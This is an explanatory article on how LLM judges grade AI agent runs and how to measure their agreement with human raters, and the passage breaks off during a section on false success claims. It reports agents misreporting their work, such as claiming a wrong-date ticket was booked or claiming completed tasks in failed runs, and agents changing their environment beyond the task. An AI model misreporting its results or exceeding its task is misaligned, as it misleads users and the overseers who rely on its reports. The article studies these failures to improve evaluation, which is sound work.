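# Interpreting LLM judge verdicts on agent runs, and analysing them together with transcripts

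## What does an LLM judge record about an agent run?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out an instruction by repeatedly calling a tool, such as a web browser or a command line, reading the result and choosing its next step. Evaluators give agents sets of tasks and grade each attempt. In many evaluations, a second language model, called the judge (or "autograder" in some papers), does the grading. It reads a record of the attempt alongside written criteria, called the rubric, and returns a verdict, which in the simplest case is pass or fail.

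Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a train ticket from Leeds to York for Thursday 14 May. On the booking site, the agent clicks Friday 15 May by mistake and pays for the ticket. The confirmation page shows Friday 15 May, but the agent tells the user, "Your ticket for Thursday 14 May is booked."

The user's request is the task. An agent run is one attempt at it, from the instruction to the state in which the agent leaves the booking system. Another run of the same agent might book the right date, which is why evaluators often run each task several times. The transcript is the ordered record of the run: messages, stated reasoning, tool calls and tool outputs (many papers call it a "trajectory" or "log"). The ticket is in the railway's database, outside the transcript, and it is for the wrong day. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes the same distinction for a flight booking,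 where the agent may write that it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

LLM judges became popular in 2023, when *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4's comparisons of chatbot answers agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time. By the following year, other groups were using models to grade the runs of web agents. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) then collected expert labels for 1,302 such runs to check how accurate the grading was.

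### What the judge reads

If the judge gets only the request and the agent's last message, it cannot find the error in the ticket run, because the message would be the same if the agent had bought the right ticket. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested this on correct runs at a simulated support desk, using a program to inject a fault into one step. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge model with 14 billion parameters, given only the request and the reply, flagged these faulty runs exactly as often as the clean runs they came from. When told to check each step, the same model flagged all of these faulty runs and none of 100 clean runs. Planted faults in a scripted environment are probably easier to spot than most real ones, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the judge would do on messier runs. The reply-only judge's failure does carry over to those runs,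 because no model can detect a difference that is absent from its input.

With the full transcript, the judge can find 15 May on the confirmation page. It also sees the agent's own commentary, which can help or mislead it. *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) describes such commentary as often optimistic. An agent may report that it clicked a button when the click missed, and an evaluator that trusts the report repeats the error.

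Agents that operate a phone or desktop also leave screenshots, and evaluators have to choose how many to give the judge. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared six judging methods on 931 Android runs that people had labelled. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, a method that used only the last screenshot and a description of its interface elements matched the human label on 76.4% of runs. A plain method that used 48 screenshots, sampled evenly over the run, matched it on 90.8%. The two methods also use different prompts, so the input does not explain the whole gap. More screenshots did not always help. At about equal cost, 16 sharper screenshots gave 91.2% agreement, while 192 heavily shrunken ones gave 86.6%.

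Even a complete set of screenshots can mislead a judge. If an agent types the right formula into a spreadsheet but closes the window before the file has saved, every screenshot looks correct. For this reason, *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* gives its judge read-only access to the machine, so it can open files and query databases. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) gives the judge completion criteria and a list of the run's database changes. In the ticket run, that list would have one entry, dated 15 May. An evaluator can also add a reference solution, here the booking that should exist, so the judge only has to compare two dates.

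When records are long, evaluators also have to decide whether the judge should select which evidence to view. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct judge, which receives the whole record in one request, from an agentic judge, which uses tools to search the record and open screenshots it selects. In the paper's tests, tool access raised the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and lowered that of Qwen 3.6 27B, so evaluators can't assume that it will make a judge more accurate.

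### What the judge returns

*AJ-Bench* (2026) includes a very simple outcome prompt. It gives the judge the instruction, the transcript and a few guidelines, then asks it to analyse why the run succeeds or fails and to end with the word TRUE or FALSE.

Some questions about a run need more than a yes-or-no answer. In *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how often agents refused cybersecurity tasks. They found yes or no too coarse, because some agents refuse at first and then do the task. Their judge (they call such detectors "scanners") instead chooses among four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal and critical refusal. Other outputs they list are counts, such as the number of failed tool calls, and ordinal scores, such as harmfulness from 0 to 5.

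Even when a judge gives a score, the result often becomes a pass or fail, based on a cut-off that someone chose. One of the judges that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025 rates runs from 1 to 5 and counts 4 and above as success. The survey *Work Agents* (2026) describes the MCP-Atlas benchmark, where the judge checks the answer for each factual claim it should contain, and the task passes if the answer covers at least 75% of those claims. Changing the cut-off can change the success rate even when the runs stay the same.

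In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two runs and picks the better one. *BabelJudge* (2026) calls this the standard approach for agent transcripts, though most of the benchmarks described here grade one run at a time. A pairwise verdict doesn't show whether either run succeeded. The wrong-date run might well beat a run that bought a ticket to Hull, even though neither bought the ticket the user asked for.

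Most judges also return an explanation, and some must cite the messages that support it. In a sample from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with tools graded a text-editing run as 100% complete with confidence 0.98, and listed each requirement with its evidence, for instance that a script file exists and has 169 bytes. Transluce's *Rubrics and Judges*, the manual for a tool that stores verdicts next to transcripts, shows that the record should also include the run, the rubric and its version, and whether the judge produced a valid answer. Dubois and colleagues advise asking for the explanation, along with the relevant passage, before the grade, because judges sometimes describe things that are plainly not in the transcript, and a citation lets a reader check this in seconds.

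A missing or malformed answer from the judge, the last item in that record, is easy to overlook. Lù and colleagues count it as an error in their 2026 benchmark. Anthropic recommends letting the judge answer "Unknown" when the evidence is too thin. Both approaches are defensible, but an evaluator who drops such runs without saying so changes which runs the success rate covers.

### Outcomes and behaviours

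An outcome verdict records whether the agent did the task, and a behaviour label records whether something specific happened during the run. The ticket run should get the outcome verdict "fail". It could also get several behaviour labels, such as "yes" for false report of success and "no" for both refusal and repetition of the same action. An agent can succeed despite a problem behaviour or fail without showing one. For example, it may loop for twenty steps and still buy the right ticket.

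Whether a side effect counts as a failure depends on the rubric. In their 2025 benchmark, Lù and colleagues asked separately whether each run succeeded, whether it caused side effects, and whether it got stuck in a cycle. An agent that bought several irrelevant products would get the side-effect label whether or not it succeeded. Their 2026 benchmark treats a harmful side effect as a type of failure, so a run that reaches its goal but publishes a text nobody asked for does not pass. Success rates under these two rubrics are not comparable, even with the same agent and the same judge.

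### Programs, judges and the pass rate

A short script can check the ticket task without a language model, by looking up the booking and comparing the date. The unit tests that a coding agent's patch must pass are also programmatic checks. *VerifierBench* (2026) sorts such checks by whether they inspect the tool calls and their arguments, the state of the environment, or the changes to the code. They are cheap to run and give the same answer every time. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) adds that models improve quickly, and when evaluators replace their LLM judge, the old scores may no longer be comparable with the new ones. Anthropic advises using programmatic checks where possible and LLM judges where necessary.

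LLM judges are needed because somebody has to write a programmatic check for every task, and many tasks have more than one right result. A market report has no expected string, and a logo can satisfy the client without matching a reference image pixel for pixel. Even where checks exist, they can be too narrow. In 2025 data from Lù and colleagues, the benchmarks' official rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 150 runs that programmatic checks had scored as failures and concluded that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong (95% interval 10.4 to 22.0). In 10.7% of the 150 runs the check rejected a task the agent had done, and in 4.7% the task was broken. One agent was failed after correctly listing five book recommendations. The error rate differed a good deal between benchmarks,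 and the audit found no wrong verdicts in 24 runs from the WorkArena benchmark. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't show how often such checks pass a bad run.

A pass rate, whether it comes from a script or a judge, hides differences between runs that behaviour labels are meant to record. An agent that refused to buy the ticket, one that bought it for the wrong day and one that found the website down all score zero. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* reports on 6,390 runs of cybersecurity tasks by agents built on nine models. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts, another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%, and several often gave up on difficult tasks. These failures lower an agent's score but are poor evidence that the model lacks the skill. The institute also notes that agents with similar pass rates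 can differ in how often they misreport their progress.

### Counting the judge's errors

To find out how good a judge is, evaluators have people grade some of the same runs. A run that carries both a verdict and a human label belongs to the calibration set. Take 100 such runs on a hard benchmark, where people pass 10 and fail 90:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People pass | 5 | 5 | 10 |
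| People fail | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The judge agrees with people on 5 + 85 = 90 runs, an accuracy of 90%. A judge that failed every run without reading it would have the same accuracy. The judge in the table also reports the right success rate, 10%, because its five wrong passes happen to cancel its five wrong fails, but half of the runs it passed are bad.

Four measures separate these things.

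- Sensitivity is the share of truly successful runs that the judge passes: 5/10 = 0.50.
- Specificity is the share of truly failed runs that the judge fails: 85/90 = 0.94.
- Precision is the share of the judge's passes that are right: 5/10 = 0.50.
- Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1: 0.50 + 0.94 − 1 = 0.44.

For a behaviour label the same formulas apply, with "the behaviour occurred" in place of "the run succeeded".

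Precision depends on the share of runs that succeed as well as on the judge. Suppose a better agent succeeds on 50 of 100 runs, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The judge now passes 25 successful runs and about 3 failed ones, so its precision rises from 0.50 to 0.90.

J does not shift in this way. It equals the share of good runs that the judge passes minus the share of bad runs that it passes, here 0.50 − 0.06. A judge that fails every run or decides by coin toss has J = 0. The judge that Mohammadi restricted to the final reply caught between 34% and 76% of the faults, depending on their type, but it flagged the clean runs just as often, so its J on those pairs of runs was zero.

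*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) shows why J is the figure to use when comparing agents. If the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, the difference between their judged success rates is the true difference multiplied by J. With J = 0.44, a true gap of 20 points appears as about 9. The paper also gives an example where choosing by accuracy selects the worse judge. On 1,000 responses, of which 8.3% violated a safety policy, judge A had an accuracy of 0.85 and a J of 0.61, while judge B had an accuracy of 0.90 and a J of 0.49. B's accuracy was higher largely because most responses were harmless. Many papers report balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is J rescaled to (J + 1)/2, or 0.72 for the judge in the table. Others report agreement coefficients such as Cohen's kappa, which adjust for agreement by chance.

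J is also incomplete, because it does not show whether a judge leans towards accepting runs or rejecting them. The 2026 benchmark of Lù and colleagues pairs screen recordings made by people either with the instruction they carried out or with a similar one that the recording does not satisfy. On its harder part, with the whole record in one request, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B accepted 95.2% of the valid recordings and rejected 43.9% of the invalid ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 56.4% and rejected 80.7%. Their J values are close, at 0.39 and 0.37, but on a set where half the runs succeed, the Qwen judge would report a success rate of 76% and the GPT judge 38%.

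## How closely do judges agree with people about agent runs?

Sensitivity, specificity and J all treat the human label as correct, so they are only as reliable as the validation study that produced the labels. Results in recent studies range from a judge that matched people on 97% of runs to one that apparently flagged none of the runs that people flagged. These studies used different judges, but also different questions, samples and ways of counting agreement.

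### Building a validation study

The simplest way to choose runs for people to check is to draw them at random from all runs. That works for outcome verdicts when a fair number of runs pass and a fair number fail, but not for rare behaviours. Suppose a judge flags 20 of 1,000 runs as refusals. A random sample of 100 runs would contain about two of those, too few to learn much from. The evaluator could check only the 20 flagged runs. If people confirm 15 of them, the judge's precision is 0.75, but its sensitivity is still unknown because nobody has checked the other 980 runs for refusals it missed.

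A stratified sample deals with both problems. The evaluator sorts the runs into groups, for example by verdict, rubric category and agent, and draws a set number from each group. Here, that could mean all 20 flagged runs and a random 80 of the 980 others. Each of those 80 represents 980/80 = 12.25 unflagged runs. If people find 15 refusals among the flagged runs and one among the 80, the estimated sensitivity is therefore 15/(15 + 12.25) = 0.55. Without the weighting, it would be 15/16 = 0.94. The weighted estimate is still rough, since with one case in 80, the 95% interval for the number of missed refusals runs from about 2 to 66.

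Raters should grade a run before they see the judge's verdict, since a well-written explanation can sway their grade. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a related problem in *OSWorld-Pro*, a benchmark with labels for every step of long desktop runs. Reviewers who commented on an annotator's finished labels were good at pointing out particular errors but struggled to give complete feedback, so the team had them label the whole run themselves first. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, where agents explain what the parts of a small neural network do, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) also hid from raters which agent had written each answer.

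Sometimes raters have to see the judge's output, because their job is to decide whether it found a known error. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this design to test a set of judges, each of which grades one aspect of a run, such as its plan or its tool calls. The raters concluded that the judges, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, had found 95% of 281 errors that experts had marked in the transcripts, including 96.9% of the tool-calling errors. When a language model did the matching instead, the same prompts scored only 78.6% on tool-calling errors. Either the raters or the model could be too generous or too strict, and the 18-point gap makes the tool-calling result uncertain.

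For *MM-ToolSandBox*, a benchmark of agents that use tools and images, three annotators received exactly what the judge received, including its prompts, so any disagreement has to come from how someone read the material. But people and judge can still miss the same error. If both see only the agent's last message in the ticket run, both will miss that the ticket is for the wrong day and agree on the wrong verdict. To check whether the verdicts are correct, the evaluator has to give raters more than the judge had, such as the booking database.

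When a criterion is partly a matter of opinion, a single rater's labels reflect that rater's taste. Using three raters and a majority vote reduces the problem and also shows how often people agree with one another. In *iPrefBench*, a benchmark of phone agents, Ning, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead had two annotators label 50 runs each, with no overlap. This covers more runs for the same effort, but when the judge and the annotator disagree, there is no way to tell which of them is mistaken. Annotators do make mistakes, and Jia and colleagues noticed that their judges sometimes flagged real errors that the experts had overlooked. Their scoring counted these correct flags as false alarms.

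### Kappa and alpha

Two graders who both fail most runs will agree often even if neither reads anything. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. Let P_o be the share of runs on which the graders agree, and P_e the share on which they would agree if each kept the same pass rate but handed out the passes at random. Then

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

In the 100-run table above, P_o is 0.90. The people and the judge each pass 10% of the runs and fail 90%, so by chance they would both pass 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01 of them and both fail 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81. P_e is therefore 0.82, and κ = (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A judge that fails every run has a kappa of 0.

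J for that table is also 0.44. Kappa and J are equal when the judge and people pass the same share of runs, or when exactly half the runs succeed. Otherwise they can differ. If the same judge, with the same error rates, graded an agent that succeeds on only 2% of tasks, J would stay at 0.44 and raw agreement would rise to 94%, but kappa would fall to 0.21. Comparing kappas from samples with very different success rates is therefore risky.

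*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of unwanted actions by coding agents, reports an extreme case of high agreement with a low kappa. Three annotators labelled a random sample of 200 runs, judging among other things whether the agent had changed its environment more than the task required, for example by installing packages. On that question, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer as the annotators on 98.0% of runs, but kappa was −0.01. The paper attributes the low kappa largely to how rare such violations are. This effect of rarity on kappa is known as the prevalence paradox.

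If both figures cover the same 200 runs, 98% agreement leaves four disagreements. Kappa would have been about 0.3 if the judge and the annotators had flagged even one run in common, so a negative value means that the judge found none of the violations that people found. The same is true of Gemini-3-Flash, which had 92.5% agreement and a kappa of −0.01. The benchmark relies on this judge, and Do and colleagues use it to report that one agent violated its environment in 53.0% of system tasks. The random sample probably held too few violations to measure the judge's sensitivity, but it certainly gives no reason to trust the 53% figure. A stratified sample would have shown, for the same money, how well the judge finds violations.

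Krippendorff's alpha (α) extends the idea to any number of graders, to incomplete labels and to numerical scores. It is defined as

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the disagreement between labels for the same run and D_e the disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. In the 100-run table, D_o is 0.10. The pool has 200 labels, 20 of them passes, so two random draws differ with probability 2 × (20/200) × (180/199) = 0.181. Alpha is 1 − 0.10/0.181 = 0.45, almost the same as kappa. With scores, alpha can count 0 against 3 as a bigger disagreement than 2 against 3. Weighted versions of kappa do this too. When Ning and colleagues compared how many unnecessary questions the judge and the annotators had counted in each run, kappa was 0.82 unweighted and 0.91 weighted.

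Readers also have to check whether a coefficient measures a judge's agreement with people or with itself. Jia and colleagues report an alpha of 0.934 for their judge of execution efficiency, but it measures agreement among five repeat runs of that judge. On the same set of transcripts, the judge matched the human score only 35.6% of the time.

Many papers describe these numbers using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" agreement and anything higher is "almost perfect". These labels are conventions unrelated to what an evaluator wants to do with the verdicts, and people apply them loosely. For example, *MM-ToolSandBox* describes all four of its candidate judges as reaching substantial agreement, although GPT-5.4 scored 0.578, below the scale's 0.61 cutoff.

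### Published agreement figures

The table gives the main results that have a kappa. In Khan and colleagues' study, two judge models read the agent's written answer and a reference, but not the transcript, and the verdict is the lower of their scores.

| Study | Judge | Human labels | Question | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 runs, 3 raters | Did the agent do the task? | 86% | 0.71 |
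| *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 100 runs, 1 rater | Did the simulated user behave plausibly? | 77% | 0.14 |
| Ning and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 runs, 1 rater per run | Does the run meet this criterion? | 95.7% | 0.89 |
| Ning and colleagues (2026) | Claude Sonnet 5 | 100 runs, 1 rater per run | Does it meet all criteria? | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| Do and colleagues (2026) | Gemini-3-Flash | 200 runs, 3 raters | Did the agent read the right files? | 96.5% | 0.85 |
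| Do and colleagues (2026) | Gemini-3-Flash | 200 runs, 3 raters | Did it follow the instructions? | 72.0% | 0.37 |
| Khan and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 tasks, 4 agents, 2 raters | Is the description of the task right? | – | 0.80 |
| Khan and colleagues (2026) | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 descriptions, 2 raters | How good is the description of this part? | – | 0.76 |

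Recent judges agree with people fairly well on whether a task was done. Jia and colleagues cite AgentRewardBench, a 2025 benchmark by Lù and colleagues, for the finding that judges often overestimate success and miss details in long transcripts. The models in that benchmark are now old, and judges no longer generally overestimate success. In the *MM-ToolSandBox* sample, people passed 44 of 100 runs and Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed 34. Claude wrongly passed 2 of the 56 failed runs and wrongly failed 12 of the 44 successful ones. Qwen 3.5-397B had a slightly higher kappa, 0.74, but erred more often by passing failed runs, with about 10 wrong passes and 3 wrong fails. The team kept Claude as its judge despite the lower kappa because they preferred missing successes to crediting failures.

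### Why the figures differ

How closely judges agree with people depends heavily on the type of question, and the best evidence comes from studies that ask the same judge several questions about the same runs. In *OSWorld-Pro*, annotators and judges answered four questions about each step: which subgoal it targets, whether that subgoal is feasible, whether the step makes progress, and whether it completes the subgoal. Wang and colleagues score the answers with macro-F1, which takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each possible answer and averages the results, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one.

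| | Second human grader | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Subgoal completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Step makes progress | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Subgoal feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |

The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising what a step is for and whether it completed the task. It is much worse at judging progress and feasibility, which Wang and colleagues suspect are more subjective. A menu option may seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu, and a step that adds both a feature and a bug could count as progress or not.

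This can explain only part of the gap. Two people labelling independently reached a kappa of 0.847 on feasibility and 0.869 on progress, so the questions were clear enough for them. But they had training and detailed guidelines, which may have settled borderline cases in ways that a judge would not guess. There are also signs that the judge is biased towards calling cases feasible. People marked 15.3% of the cases as infeasible, while GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% with reasoning switched off and only 5.1% at its highest reasoning setting. Its feasibility score fell from 67.5 to 61.9 between those two settings.

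The high figures in *iPrefBench* fit the same pattern. Its criteria are specific, for instance that the agent booked the user's usual restaurant for the intended time and party size. The judge also receives the user's profile and the intended values, so it mostly compares a screen with a known answer. By contrast, for the instruction-following question in *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, the judge has to work out from the entire log whether the agent met every requirement.

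With graded scores, the agreement rate depends heavily on how close two scores must be to count as a match. Jia and colleagues had their judges score 59 test runs from 0 to 3, while one person scored the same runs and another checked those scores. After they merged the two middle scores, agreement ranged from 35.6% for efficiency to 88.1% for logical consistency, with a mean of 73.1% across six judges. They suspect that the efficiency judge marked runs down for errors unrelated to efficiency. Yet on the original scale, this judge was within one point of the human score on 94.9% of runs, a figure that on its own would make it look like one of the better judges.

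The base rate, meaning how common each answer is, can also make raw agreement look good or bad. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, a language model plays the user, and the judge uses a second rubric to assess whether it behaved plausibly. The human rater said it did in 90 of 100 runs. The judge agreed with the rater 77% of the time, which is worse than the 90% it would have scored by always answering yes. The judge caught 4 of the 10 bad cases and raised 17 false alarms.

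A judge can also agree with people more often on whole tasks than on individual criteria. In *iPrefBench*, where tasks have five criteria on average, the judge agrees with people on 95.7% of criteria and 97.0% of whole tasks. If its errors were independent and each one changed the result, it would agree on only about 80% of whole tasks (0.957 to the fifth power). One clear failure is enough to fail a task, so disagreements about its other criteria don't change the result. The errors probably also cluster in a few runs.

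Run length may also affect agreement. Do and colleagues inspected the judges' reasoning and found most disagreements in runs with exceptionally long logs. The phone agents in *iPrefBench* averaged between 21 and 26 steps and had to stop at 50, which probably made the runs easier to judge. The studies also differ in their judges, tasks and inputs, so comparing them cannot show how much run length affects agreement.

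A judge cannot agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. Researchers often call agreement between human raters the human ceiling. In the study by Khan and colleagues, the two raters had a kappa of 0.96 on whether an agent had described the task correctly and 0.83 on the quality of its descriptions of single parts. The judges' 0.80 on tasks is higher than their 0.76 on parts, but it is the weaker result because it is further below the agreement between the raters.

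A judge can look closer to the human ceiling than it is if annotators are compared with each other but the judge is compared with their majority vote, which is a steadier target than any one person. The *MM-ToolSandBox* study makes this comparison. Any two annotators agreed on 89.3% of runs on average, with a mean kappa of 0.782, and the paper calls Claude 4.5 Sonnet's kappa of 0.709 close to that ceiling. When three people give yes-or-no labels, every split run has one dissenter and two disagreeing pairs, so an average agreement of 89.3% means that the annotators split on 16 of the 100 runs. With 16 dissenting labels out of 300, the average annotator matched the majority on 94.7% of runs, compared with 86% for the judge. These figures slightly favour the annotators, because each annotator's own vote helps to form the majority. The cleanest solution is to compare the judge with each annotator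 separately, as the annotators are compared with each other.

### Does high agreement make a judge reliable?

Authors tend to conclude that a judge is reliable because it agrees with their annotators. Ning and colleagues do this for *iPrefBench*, and their figures are the best of the group. There are several reasons to be more cautious.

A hundred runs is a small sample. For 97 matches in 100, the 95% interval is about 92% to 99%, which is still good. *MM-ToolSandBox* reports 86 matches in 100, which gives an interval of 78% to 91%. Error rates are less certain than overall agreement because each depends on only some of the runs. The *MM-ToolSandBox* judge had a sensitivity of 0.73 on 44 successful runs, and the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.58 to 0.84. The sample has 20 runs from each of five agent configurations. If a judge matched people on 17 of one agent's 20 runs, the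 interval would be 64% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether the judge treats two agents alike.

The teams also check their own judges, sometimes on the same runs they used to choose them. Do and colleagues tried three models on their 200 runs, kept the one with the highest agreement, and report its agreement on those same runs. This favours whichever model happened to do well on that sample, so the published figure is probably somewhat high. Jia and colleagues avoided this by developing their prompts on half the transcripts and testing them on the other half. Agreement on efficiency was 48.3% in the development half and 35.6% in the test half, while agreement on logical consistency rose from 79.3% to 88.1%. Differences this large between two sets of nearly 60 runs are a reason to be cautious about any single figure based on 100 runs.

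A bigger worry is that agreement may not carry over to another agent. The validation sample included runs from four of the twelve models on the main *MM-ToolSandBox* leaderboard, so nobody checked the judge on the other eight. Those eight include the smallest models, and *MM-ToolSandBox* reports that small models tend to fail by choosing the wrong actions, while strong ones more often misread a detail in an image. A missing action is presumably easier for a judge to notice than a wrong digit copied from a photo. If so, the judge's specificity will vary between agents with the mix of failures they produce, even when the judge and the rubric stay the same.

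The efficiency judge of Jia and colleagues matched people 35.6% of the time on runs of a web-research agent and 88.2% of the time on 17 runs of a commercial data-analysis agent. The agent alone may not account for the whole difference, because the team had adapted part of the prompt to the second agent and 17 runs are very few. Still, the second figure alone would have given readers a badly wrong idea of how this type of judge does on the research agent. Prompts often have to change with the agent. For example, Do and colleagues wrote separate versions of their file-reading prompt for different agent frameworks, because each logs its actions differently. A pooled agreement figure does not show whether all the versions work.

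A second LLM judge can't replace new human labels. Ning and colleagues regraded all their runs with Gemini 3.7 Flash, which agreed with Claude Sonnet 5 on 95.9% of criteria (κ = 0.91). This makes it less likely that the results come from a quirk of one model. But they didn't compare Gemini with the human annotators, and the two models would also agree wherever they misread a screen in the same way.

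An evaluator who reuses a benchmark's judge for a new agent should therefore have people label some of that agent's own runs, including ones the judge did not flag. Publishing the four counts of the pass-fail table for each agent also helps, as *MM-ToolSandBox* does for its whole sample. Readers can then calculate kappa, sensitivity and specificity as well as agreement, which they could not do from "86% agreement" alone.

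## Which mistakes do judges make when they read agent runs?

Agreement figures show how often a judge is wrong, but fixing the judge also requires knowing why. A judge that never received the booking record needs more evidence, while more evidence may not help a judge that had the record and still believed the agent's message. Researchers have studied several causes of judge error on agent runs, though the research is much stronger for some than for others.

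### The evidence never reached the judge

To attribute a judge's mistake to its input, a researcher needs runs whose errors are known exactly. Mohammadi gets them through fault injection. Software engineers have long used this method to test error detectors, planting known defects and counting how many the detector finds. At the simulated support desk, a script handles refund requests without mistakes. It verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or escalates the case, and replies. A program then changes one step and replays the run, so the tool outputs stay consistent with the change. The test set has 100 clean runs and 300 faulty ones, 50 for each of six types of fault. In one type, the agent skips the eligibility check. In another, it refunds the full price when the shop should keep a restocking fee. The support desk accepts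 both actions, as a real payment system would.

Four of the six types of fault leave the reply to the customer unchanged. Mohammadi's reply-only judge (Qwen2.5 14B, a 2024 model, run in August 2026) flagged 34% to 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, and flagged their clean versions just as often. The rate for each type depended only on which replies the judge tends to flag. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs that ended in a full refund, and none of the 50 clean runs that ended in an escalation because the order was too old, non-refundable or someone else's. The program can skip an eligibility check only in runs where a refund is due, so the judge seemed to catch 74% of skipped checks, but only 34% of the faults that can occur in any run.

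Paired discrimination (Δ) removes this effect by comparing faulty runs with their clean parents, the runs that the program altered to make them. Δ is the share of faulty runs that the judge flags minus the share of clean parents that it flags, and it is zero for all four types.

Δ's formula resembles J's, but J would have overstated this judge's ability. The judge flagged 74% of the runs with a skipped check and 33% of all clean runs, so J would be 0.41. The 33% is low because half of the clean runs are of a kind that this judge never flags. Δ is also low for a judge that flags almost everything. Llama 3.1 8B, which saw every step, flagged 397 of the 400 runs. Its sensitivity (also called recall) was 99%, but its Δ was about zero.

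When Mohammadi showed the 14B judge every step and told it to check each one, Δ on the four types rose to 1.00. This changed both what the judge saw and what it had to do, so in October 2026 Mohammadi ran all four combinations of the two changes.

| Judge sees | Judge is told to check | Clean runs flagged | Δ, reply unchanged | Δ, reply changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply only | The reply | 22.7% | 0.00 | 0.46 |
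| Reply only | Each step | 15.6% | −0.01 | 0.49 |
| All steps | The reply | 0% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| All steps | Each step | 0% | 1.00 | 0.53 |

As expected, the judge had to see the agent's steps to catch faults that didn't change the reply. Its instructions also mattered. When it saw every step but was told to judge the reply, it still caught every refund that the agent made without a check or for the wrong amount, but only 32 of 50 requests for an invented product code and 6 of 50 calls to the wrong tool.

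The step check raised no false alarms on clean runs, but it took about three times as long per run. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate in the August test could be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of an agent's runs were faulty, only 55% of the judge's flags would be right.

The advantage also disappeared on real runs. Mohammadi used Qwen2.5 14B as the agent in 60 runs and labelled them with a rule-based program. The program found 13 faulty runs, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking judge flagged 6 of the 13 faulty runs and 4 of the other 47, while the reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13 and 18 of the 47. J was 0.38 for the step check and 0.46 for the reply alone. Stopping early usually changes the agent's reply, so the reply-only judge had evidence of the fault in these runs. The sample is tiny, the program can't detect two of the six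 fault types, and the same model was both agent and judge.

Programs can fail in the same way. A rule that required the script's exact order of steps caught all 50 wrong-tool faults with no false alarms on clean runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 real runs that the original rules had passed, mostly because the agent had escalated more than once.

### The agent claims a success it did not achieve

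In the ticket run, the confirmation page shows Friday and the agent reports a ticket for Thursday. A judge that sees the whole transcript has the evidence to reject the claim, but it may not compare the two. One of Mohammadi's fault types tests this by adding an invented promise to an otherwise correct reply. The 14B judge saw every step and caught 9 of 50 such runs. It caught all eight runs where the added sentence was about an apology voucher, but only one of the 42 that used one of the other three sentences. In one run, the agent told the customer that it had cancelled a subscription, which appears nowhere else in the transcript. The judge went through all six steps and passed the run with a confidence of 0.92.

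Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, calls such claims false successes and looks for them in 9,876 public runs of tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark that checks the final state of a database. The agents, built on eight models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, failed 1,730 of these runs. In 616 of the failures (36%), the agent's last message claimed that the job was done. The share was 13% for GPT-5.2 and 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was nearly half in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated user can check the result independently. Advani suggests that this check may discourage false claims, but telecom is the only domain that has it, and telecom also differs from the other domains in other ways.

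A run counts as a false success if the database check fails and the last message contains a phrase such as "has been processed" but no admission of failure. The label therefore covers both agents that did nothing and agents that did the wrong thing, like the one that bought the Friday ticket.

Advani gave five judges a sample of 295 runs and asked whether the agent had completed the task. Each judge answered yes or no with a confidence, and Advani combined the two into a failure score. Advani reports the results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher failure score than a randomly chosen real success. A judge that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect judge has 1. For plain yes-or-no verdicts, AUROC equals balanced accuracy, so an AUROC of 0.64 would correspond to a J of 0.28.

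| Input or instruction | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 0.488 | 0.576 | 0.530 | 0.573 | 0.478 |
| Last message removed | 0.521 | 0.640 | 0.534 | 0.551 | 0.554 |
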